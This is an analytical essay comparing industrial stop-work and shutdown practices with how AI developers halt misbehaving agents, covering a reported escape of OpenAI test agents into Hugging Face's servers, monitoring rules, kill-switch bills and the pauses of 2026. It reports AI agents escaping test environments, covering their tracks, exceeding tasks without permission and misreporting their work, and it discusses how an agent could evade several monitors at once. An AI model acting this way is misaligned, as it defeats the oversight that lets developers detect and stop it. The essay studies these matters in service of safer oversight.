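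According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and staff may have halted some of them in time. A full list with the times of each alert and halt would show how often OpenAI's staff stop agents before they do harm, which the Hugging Face case alone cannot show.

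## Rules that make stopping easier, and how they have fared

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after the attack on Hugging Face, and lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento want to ensure that developers can shut down their models. Older industries have used similar remedies for decades, and in some of them people stop work many times a day.

### Stop-work authority on a carrier deck

On an American aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck may suspend flight operations without asking anyone. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied carriers in the 1980s and described this in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) as an obligation as well as a right. Officers don't punish a sailor who suspends operations unnecessarily, and they often publicly congratulate one who turns out to be right. Landing signal officers, who watch each approach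 from beside the landing area, can also wave off an aircraft, and the pilot must then climb away and try again.

Promising not to punish mistakes removes much of the personal risk of using stop-work authority. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick et al., 1999) describes an extreme case. A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony, although he had caused the problem.

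It also helps that a wave-off usually has only minor consequences. On the straight decks of early carriers, an aircraft that missed the arresting wires could run into a barrier or parked planes. In the 1950s the Navy began angling the landing area so that a pilot who missed the wires could take off again, and a failed landing now usually means some extra fuel and a few minutes' delay.

Naval aviation lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and roughly 40 a year by the mid-1990s. By then the Navy also flew less and had improved its maintenance, training and procedures, so we can't tell how much the right to stop contributed to the decline.

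Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig also had stop-work authority, at least on paper, but that authority is of little use to workers who have accepted a harmless explanation for a warning sign. On April 20, 2010, they tested whether cement had sealed an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the pressure readings indicated that it had not. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the accident, they accepted a colleague's theory that a "bladder effect" explained the readings. Nobody stopped the job, and the well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

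Workers' right to stop work can also weaken when managers praise it in training but complain about the lost time when someone uses it. American regulators made stop-work authority compulsory offshore in 2013. They also required companies to make clear who has ultimate authority on each installation, which would have helped on Piper Alpha.

### The Toyota cord

A Toyota assembly worker who notices a fault pulls a cord above the line or, in newer plants, presses a button. A light and a tune call the team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops unless the team leader fixes the problem and cancels the call before the car reaches a marked position, usually within a minute or so.

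This default-to-stop rule reverses the usual burden of proof. The line stops unless the team leader acts, so the worker doesn't have to show that the fault is serious. The short delay before the line stops keeps most calls from becoming stoppages. Kazuhiro Mishina's *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A.* (1992), a business school case about the company's Kentucky plant, reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that typically only one of those pulls stopped the line.

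American workers took to the system quickly at a factory in Fremont, California. General Motors had closed the plant in 1982, and it reopened two years later as a joint venture managed by Toyota. Paul Adler found in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993) that about 85 percent of the hourly workforce came from the old plant. By the end of 1986, the plant was more than twice as productive as it had been under General Motors. The cord was only one of many changes, but the result shows that letting workers stop a line frequently need not ruin its output.

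The cord works well for assembly faults, because workers can see them. It could not protect Toyota from design faults, and in 2009 and 2010 the company recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking accelerator pedals. Its president, Akio Toyoda, told Congress that the company had grown too fast and confused its priorities, which were supposed to put safety and quality before volume.

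Airlines have a default-to-stop rule that works much less well. Pilots are supposed to abandon the landing and go around if the aircraft is not at the right speed, height and angle by a set point in its approach. They do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a study by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis for the Flight Safety Foundation.

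The other 97 percent nearly always end in a safe landing, and each one makes the rule look too strict. Many pilots consider the criteria unrealistic, and airline managers often don't know how rarely crews comply, or do little about it. This is close to normalization of deviance, except that the rule is still in the manual.

Airline pilots mostly judge their own approaches, while a landing signal officer watches each naval pilot's approach and makes the final decision. Naval pilots also land on a short, moving deck, where a bad approach is much more likely to end badly. Both differences probably help carriers enforce the rule, and the officer's role is easier to copy in other workplaces.

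### Reactors that trip themselves

An automatic trigger can halt a system without anyone having to diagnose the fault or find the nerve to act, as in the five-second market pause of 2010. Nuclear reactors have the longest record of such halts. According to industry figures, the median American reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, or about one every six weeks of operation. By about 2000 the median was zero.

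The plants achieved this by finding the causes of needless trips, replacing unreliable parts and improving maintenance and testing, not by switching off the triggers. Serious events reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also fell, which would be surprising if the trips had merely stopped working. Toyota similarly treats a line stop as a reason to find out what went wrong.

Counting shutdowns can also discourage them. The NRC increases its oversight of a reactor that has more than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours, including those that operators start by hand. When the commission introduced this measure in 2000, nuclear companies warned that it might make operators hesitate before shutting down a reactor. The count helps identify unreliable plants, but a manager who sets a target for it gives staff a reason to keep the reactor running during an alarm.

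Automatic equipment can also fail without anyone noticing. At the Salem plant in New Jersey on February 25, 1983, the instruments signaled a shutdown, but the circuit breakers that should have released the control rods didn't open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. Investigators discovered that the breakers had failed the same way three days earlier. An operator had shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so everyone thought the automatic system had worked.

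### Shutdown drills

Drills can reveal a broken stop mechanism before an emergency does, and they give people practice at a decision they may otherwise face only once in a career. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments and found that performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average after more than a year without practice. After a drop that large, a person who started in the middle of the group would perform worse than about 92 percent of freshly trained people.

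Familiar drills prepare operators less well than they appear to. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), by Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, reports how 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator handled emergencies that airlines regularly train for, such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded quickly and much as their manuals prescribed when an emergency came in the way they knew from training, but their responses were slower and more varied when it came unexpectedly. The study is small, but it suggests that pilots partly learn to pass the test.

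A realistic drill has to surprise people and include the part they find hardest. Enbridge's leak drills left out the alarms that its staff later explained away. A drill in which everyone knows the alarm is real would test the stop button and the telephone list, but not whether staff can diagnose the problem. An AI developer could mix a realistic fake alert in with the real ones and time how long staff take to pause the activity. The pause would use up some computing time, which is probably why companies would be tempted to announce the drill or run it on a system nobody needs.

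### High reliability and normal accidents

Researchers disagree about whether any organization can keep up such habits for long. La Porte and Roberts belonged to a group at Berkeley that studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had far fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. The group called them high-reliability organizations. Their staff worry constantly about failure, train continually and have several people check the same thing. On a carrier, officers give orders by rank on a quiet day, but when the deck is busy they defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

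The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will occasionally have serious accidents whatever their managers do. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little slack for recovery. Perrow thought no organization could both let people on the spot use their own judgment, as complexity requires, and train them to obey central orders quickly, as tight coupling requires.

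Weick argued in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987) that a strong culture can reconcile central control with local decisions. If everyone shares the same assumptions about what matters, the people in charge can let a junior sailor decide, because they expect him to decide much as they would. The carrier's stop rule, for example, is a central rule that every sailor learns, but it leaves the decision to the person who sees the danger.

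Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the case to favor high-reliability theory, since there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found a long series of close calls. On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence. He set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. At Volk Field, in Wisconsin, a miswired alarm sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no practice alerts. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

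Both camps can cite this incident as evidence. A high-reliability theorist can note that somebody checked and stopped the aircraft in time. Sagan emphasizes that a safety device caused the danger. He also argues that organizations learn less than they should from such episodes because they tend to hide them or blame individuals. La Porte objected that his group had only tried to explain some unusually good records and had never promised that these organizations would avoid all accidents.

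The dispute is hard to settle because the worst accidents are rare under either theory. If an organization has halted successfully n times out of n, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at the usual 95 percent level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 successful halts without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, but after only three it could be as high as 63 percent. A carrier crew can collect hundreds of wave-offs in a short time, so its reliability is well established. Nobody can establish this way how reliably a government would stop an accidental nuclear war.

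The evidence that people stop reliably is therefore strongest where they stop often, lose little by it and soon find out whether they were right, and much weaker where stopping is rare and expensive. Perrow's critics may be right that culture can help a great deal, but aircraft carrier crews maintain theirs through constant practice, and a company can't practice for a rare emergency nearly as often.

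### OpenAI's 30 minutes and Enbridge's ten

OpenAI uses AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, who may end the experiment. The company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes of the page that the alert was a false positive.

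If both delays lasted as long as allowed, an agent could run for an hour after the monitor first flagged it. That would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to spread. If staff had still been unsure on July 19, the 30-minute rule would have required a pause at about 12:33 p.m., five hours before they began to stop the tests.

Enbridge's ten-minute rule, which the company had adopted after an earlier spill, looks similar but demanded much less of anyone who wanted to continue:

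| | Enbridge in 2010 | OpenAI since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Abnormal pressure or flow | A page about a serious alert |
| Time allowed | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| What allows staff to continue | A reason for the readings | A conclusive finding that the alert is false |
| Who approves a restart | Regional management, unless staff called the alarm false | OpenAI has promised to specify this |

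OpenAI's wording is better because it requires a conclusive finding, and a plausible story is not one. But the rule's effect depends on what counts as "false". On June 27 the responders correctly traced the alert to a hacking test. Read strictly, the alert was true because agents really were scanning the network, so the rule would have required a pause. Someone else might call the same alert a false positive because scanning is expected in a hacking test. Enbridge's analysts could call a leak alarm false once they had blamed it on column separation, and OpenAI's rule would weaken in the same way if responders could dismiss an alert because they knew which test had caused it.

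Staff could also stretch the time limit. Enbridge's staff used a draft procedure that started the ten minutes later, and they got used to running over the limit. OpenAI's staff might restart the clock when a new team joins the discussion, or treat several alerts about the same test as one that someone has already checked. They would have a good excuse if false alarms were common. If the monitors raised 200 false alarms in an ordinary week and each took one person half an hour to check, the checks would take 100 hours of work, and more if three teams had to agree. If the staff could not clear 5 percent of the alarms in time, they would have to pause ten harmless activities every week. After a few months, they would probably interpret "conclusively" more loosely.

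OpenAI could guard against this by listing in advance what responders must check before they call an alert false. It could also have people who don't depend on the test's results review a sample of dismissed alerts. A rising share of dismissals, or many that come in the 29th minute, would be an early sign of trouble. Pausing a test also has to lose little work, which is the case if the test can resume from where it stopped. Staff who would have to restart a week-long run have a reason to look for an explanation that lets them dismiss the alert.

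OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within "a short period of time". This would stop the agents from carrying on when a responder is asleep or overloaded. OpenAI had not finished the system when it published its report in August, and did not say how long the period would be.

Trains have long had a similar device, a pedal or handle that applies the brakes if the driver releases it. It failed at Waterfall, Australia, in 2003, when a driver apparently had a heart attack and the weight of his legs held the pedal in place. The train derailed, and he and six passengers died. OpenAI's version would fail in much the same way if a tired engineer, or a script, could acknowledge the page without looking at the alert. It should therefore require the engineer to make a decision about the test and give a reason that someone else can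 check later.

### Being able to stop and having to stop

Most of the laws proposed in 2026 would ensure that someone can shut down an AI model. Few specify when anyone must do so, even though people at Enbridge, Knight and OpenAI could have stopped their systems long before they did.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut their models down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, so the secretary would not have to wait for deaths or heavy losses. But the secretary would not be required to give the order. The developer would have to report an incident within 15 days, but would have no duty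 to halt on its own initiative.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which prompted much of the interest in it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill is aimed at systems companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. One could argue that the bill would still apply, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test and the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in a version with more safeguards. Congress could settle the question by specifying that the exemption ends when a model leaves the test environment.

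Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. But a developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to shut the model down. The government could also sue. The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, although the department might add that requirement in its rules.

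Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

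A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses more on the decision to halt. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would allow a halt before an incident, but an official might find it hard to prove that a risk was "imminent" while there was still time to act.

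On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that told state agencies to report on the idea of an AI kill switch by November 16 but did not impose one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that contained a kill switch, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. In the order, Newsom also asked how an independent organization could keep verifying that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Of the American proposals, this comes closest to a regular drill.

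The agencies' report recommends both kinds of duty. Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and would have to report any critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State officials could order a halt with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the order would take effect immediately, before any court review. "Compelling evidence" is a hard standard to meet, as the NRC's staff found at Davis-Besse, but a serious risk is easier to show than an actual loss of control.

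Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The design must also help these people notice when they are trusting the system too much. Article 26 requires an organization that uses such a system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, even without proof of harm. However, the act exempts most testing before a product goes on the market, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's tests either.

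| Rule | Must someone be able to stop? | Who decides to stop? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, large developers | The developer, or the homeland security secretary after an incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes, sellers of advanced models | The developer | Blocked in the Senate |
| California's recommendations | Yes, with a demonstration | The developer, or the state if the developer fails to contain the danger | Draft legislation, not yet passed |
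| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, makers of high-risk systems | The organization using the system, which must suspend it in some cases | Law, but these duties don't apply yet |

An amendment in July postponed the European duties until December 2027 at the earliest, The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The United Kingdom has relied on advice. Its National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance in August, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law because the centre is not a regulator.

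Ted Lieu, who introduced the House bill, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. In California, Governor Newsom wants action on AI safety bills within 30 days, a deadline he set on November 23 (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on December 7, which leaves them about two weeks.

### Disruption and misuse

Paul objected to the Senate bill on the grounds that AI will soon be part of search engines, medicine and much of the rest of the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. A hospital that loses its software mid-shift could harm patients, so the harm from a halt may be much larger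 than the developer's lost revenue.

The House bill partly addresses this. It would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, and could require developers to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Moving to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault. Customers can also prepare. If a hospital practices working without the model for an hour, a real shutdown will be less dangerous, and officials will find it easier to order one.

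A government could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticized it. Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. These terms are harsh on a company that has done nothing wrong, but if an appeal suspended the order, a dangerous model could keep running for days.

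California's panel proposes more protection. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed, and a developer could ask a court to suspend the order. The state's emergency office would also have to investigate every shutdown, which would expose political abuse and create a record of needless halts. Officials could use that record to improve the rule, but if they feared blame, they could also treat it as a reason never to invoke the rule.

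Outsiders might also misuse a stop mechanism. A criminal who got hold of a developer's shutdown controls could cut off millions of users at once, and someone who learned what sets off the monitors could trigger pauses on purpose. Anadolu notes that the House bill would not give the government direct access to developers' servers, so an attacker would have no central switch to seize. However, an official who wanted a model stopped would first have to reach someone at the company who would do it.

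## Does the accident record predict late shutdowns of AI?

People who expect late shutdowns of AI because of what happened in industrial accidents rely on three premises:

1. Certain conditions, such as frequent false alarms, costly stops and unclear authority, make people likely to halt a failing system late.
2. AI developers work under these conditions.
3. No difference between AI and industrial plant cancels their effect.

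They conclude that developers will halt some dangerous AI systems too late.

The conclusion that AI will be halted late is already true in at least one case, because OpenAI began halting its hacking tests eight days after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since changed its rules and monitoring, so that case doesn't settle whether future halts will also be late. The argument is more interesting as a prediction that late halts will continue despite such changes.

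### Inquiries mostly study failures

Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha are famous because something went badly wrong there. When an operator stops a pump in time, there is usually no inquiry, and often no record outside the company.

The NTSB's 2005 review of pipeline accidents found late recognition in 10 of 13 cases, or 77 percent. But a leak that someone catches quickly spills less and is less likely to attract investigators. If investigators study a share a of the late cases and a share b of the prompt ones, and find L late and T prompt, the true rate of late recognition is

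L / (L + T × a / b)

Suppose investigators study every late shutdown but only one prompt shutdown in 100. The review's three prompt cases would then represent 300, and the true rate of late shutdowns would be 10 in 310, or about 3 percent, rather than 10 in 13. The review is compatible with either rate, because nobody knows how many prompt cases it missed. The same is true of the other industries, so we cannot use the accident record to estimate how often people halt a failing system too late.

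The accident record is also weaker evidence about causes than it looks. Dozens of alarms were lit in Three Mile Island's control room before the accident, but they were also lit on days when nothing happened. To show that crowded alarm panels delay operators, we would need to know how crowded the panels were when operators halted a failing system in time.

Some studies count both outcomes, with mixed results. Airline pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, and students in an experiment ignored alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms had been false. But air traffic controllers who received more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones.

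Hindsight also makes some warnings look much clearer than they were. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, some of those agents had escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks. A reader in June would have seen 44 worrying incidents without knowing which kind would next reach another company's servers. Since July it has been easy to read the report as a forecast of the Hugging Face attack.

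So the first premise is reasonable if it means that these conditions can delay a halt. Investigators have traced such delays minute by minute in several accidents, and experiments support parts of the explanation. But the premise goes beyond the evidence if "likely" means more often than not.

AI developers could provide better numbers on late shutdowns than any of these industries. If OpenAI's staff were late to halt only one of the 80-odd incidents in California's complaint, the rate is about 1 percent. If they were late in the 27 that the company had made public, it is about a third.

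### Alerts, rivals and revenue

AI developers have to find rare dangers among many harmless events. In July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Its staff found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each break-in took up one run, one run in 47,000 was dangerous. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms and at most three true ones. Outsiders know little about how many alerts the developers' staff receive, or how many are false.

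According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, concentrating instead on the work it considered riskiest. The new monitoring covers much more, but it needs roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which gives managers an ongoing reason to cut it back once the memory of the attack fades.

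Competition is easy to document. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced a pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the pause could put their releases on different schedules. Days before the announcement, Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in what Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes as an effort to regain the initiative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

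Anthropic weakened its rule on stopping in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A rule like this is weakest when rivals are close, which is when the pressure to continue is greatest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

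Anthropic has a serious argument for this position. As Fudan University summarizes it, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind its competitors without achieving its broader safety goals. A halt is worthwhile when p > C / (L × e), where e is the share of the harm that the halt would prevent. Competition reduces e because a rival may build the same dangerous system anyway.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, uses illustrative numbers to argue that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60 percent when somebody else does. That follows from those numbers, but the same reasoning would also favor building at 30 and 20 percent. A developer that reasons only this way will not stop for any level of danger as long as it believes its rivals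 are worse. Amodei does claim to have an absolute limit. He believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The argument about rivals also applies only to giving up a whole line of development. When OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, stopping them would have prevented further damage whatever Anthropic was doing. So competition is a good reason to expect developers to keep building risky models, but a weaker reason to expect them to hesitate to stop agents they have caught breaking into a system.

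The second premise is mostly right, then, but the evidence shows that the pressures exist, not that they decided any particular case.

### How AI differs from a reactor

Developers can stop most AI training much more easily than engineers can stop a reactor. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. Nothing in the machine stays dangerously hot, so halting it rarely creates a new hazard. Stopping mainly leaves computers idle and delays work, though the losses can be large. OpenAI writes that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

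A halt that causes little disruption is worthwhile even at a lower probability of harm, but people who see no problem still have no reason to order one. OpenAI could have paused its June test without much disruption, and responders still advised against it. Enbridge could have kept its pipeline shut for another hour or two while somebody checked the ground near Marshall. In both cases, the staff had an explanation that made a halt seem unnecessary.

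Automation may help more. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has built a system that blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It works like a reactor trip, stopping the agent before anyone has diagnosed the problem. This could prevent many late halts if the system recognizes the behavior. Fortune also describes OpenAI's 30-minute rule as an automatic pause, but OpenAI says its teams "are expected to pause the activity". This difference matters because people who are only expected to pause can still persuade themselves not to.

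Other differences make AI harder to halt:

- Someone can copy a model. OpenAI found another version of its main model running ten days after the July alert, and that was inside its own company. If thieves or the model itself moved a copy elsewhere, OpenAI could switch off every computer it owned without ending the danger.
- Customers come to depend on a model. A test run matters mainly to the researchers, but a hospital or a bank may need the finished product every minute. As AI spreads, halting it will become more like closing a pipeline that supplies a city.
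- An AI can respond to being monitored, and a valve cannot. The relief valve at Three Mile Island would have leaked in the same way whoever was watching.

An agent that tries to avoid detection can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose three independent monitors each catch 90 percent of a certain kind of misbehavior, so all three miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If an agent can evade all three in 5 percent of cases, the miss rate rises to at least 5 percent, or 50 times as high.

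There is some evidence that this could happen. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. Its own tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is reassuring about easy routes, but an agent trying to hide its activity may use harder ones.

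So the third premise is plausible but less certain than the second. Automatic stops could remove much of the delay for familiar kinds of misbehavior in tests, where an interruption does little harm. They offer less protection against misbehavior that nobody anticipated or that an agent hides. The accident record provides little evidence about hidden misbehavior, because none of the machines in it was trying to deceive its operators.

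### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the argument is that AI developers repeatedly stopped or postponed their own work in the second half of 2026:

| Start | What the developer held back | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI's work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Worrying test results, but no reported harm from Astra | Varied by project |
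| August | One kind of OpenAI training for its latest models | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic's outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Break-ins at three organizations | Several weeks |
| September 20 | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | An agent's unauthorized internet access | 11 days |
| September 28 | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Release abandoned |
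| November | The first stage of training for Anthropic's next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Two of the six clearly followed harm to outsiders, and three came before any known harm from the model concerned. The September pause is harder to classify because OpenAI says it contained the agent that reached the internet, but KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with earlier intrusions on government websites.

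The developers acted earliest when they were deciding whether to start something. OpenAI paused before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused before training its next model. These decisions are more like NASA's decision whether to launch Challenger than Enbridge's decision whether to shut down a running pipeline. Staff can test a model for weeks before releasing it, and the situation does not worsen while they decide. The pauses are therefore strong evidence that competition does not always prevent restraint, but weaker evidence that staff will stop a running agent in time.

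The August 7 pause is the clearest counterexample because it stopped work already under way. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might be capable of very dangerous hacking, and the company could not rule this out, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It halted the affected work without waiting for proof. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking abilities. But the pause came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack, and the company might have been less cautious otherwise.

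The case of GPT-6.1 Astra also differed from Challenger. OpenAI dropped the model's release after researchers raised concerns during testing, Maxwell Zeff of The Wall Street Journal reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. It "didn't quite meet the bar", in words quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and that was enough to stop the release without proof that the model would cause a disaster.

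### How broad and how long

None of these pauses stopped all of a company's AI work. Fortune (2026) reports that during the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and its work on products for customers. Until August 28, it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. On September 3 it released Astra, 27 days after pausing parts of the work on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability and the most capable model it had broadly released.

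A company may reasonably pause to build safeguards and resume once it has them, so that timing doesn't show that the pause was a sham. Anthropic likewise resumed most of its paused work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But outsiders could not always check whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on October 1, and three weeks later METR and Redwood had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found.

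OpenAI paused training twice for a total of 25 days, or about a fifth of the time between its discovery of the attack on July 20 and the end of November. That share overstates the interruption, because the first pause covered only some training. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing new models. By November 23 it was bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's paying users, according to MacRumors (2026).

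Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to explain as a response to harm that had already happened. Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), 11 days after the company's shares began trading. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have also moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

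Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei refers to "costly delays", but investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's price change can have many causes, but this one counts against the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

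There are two reasons for doubt. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and was calling a natural gap a pause. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the original schedule. The delay is also short given how fast the company is moving. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a year's progress now takes six months, a six-week delay stretches that to about seven and a half months, which is still 1.6 times the old pace.

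Anthropic's new waiting period is a similar compromise. The company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, but says it doesn't always.

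### Others who have compared AI with industrial accidents

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside drew on industrial accidents in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They treat organizational failure as a source of catastrophe separate from malicious use, competition and AIs that escape control. They argue from Challenger and Chernobyl that well-meaning experts can still cause disasters, and they think AI developers are in a worse position because engineers understand rockets and reactors much better than anyone understands a large AI model. They recommend a strong safety culture and several layers of protection.

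Their argument covers accidents in general rather than late shutdowns, and it has the same selection problem because it relies on famous disasters. But it doesn't depend on greed or rivalry, so it fits the events of June 27 fairly well. OpenAI's responders may have continued the test only because they believed a hacking test was supposed to produce hacking.

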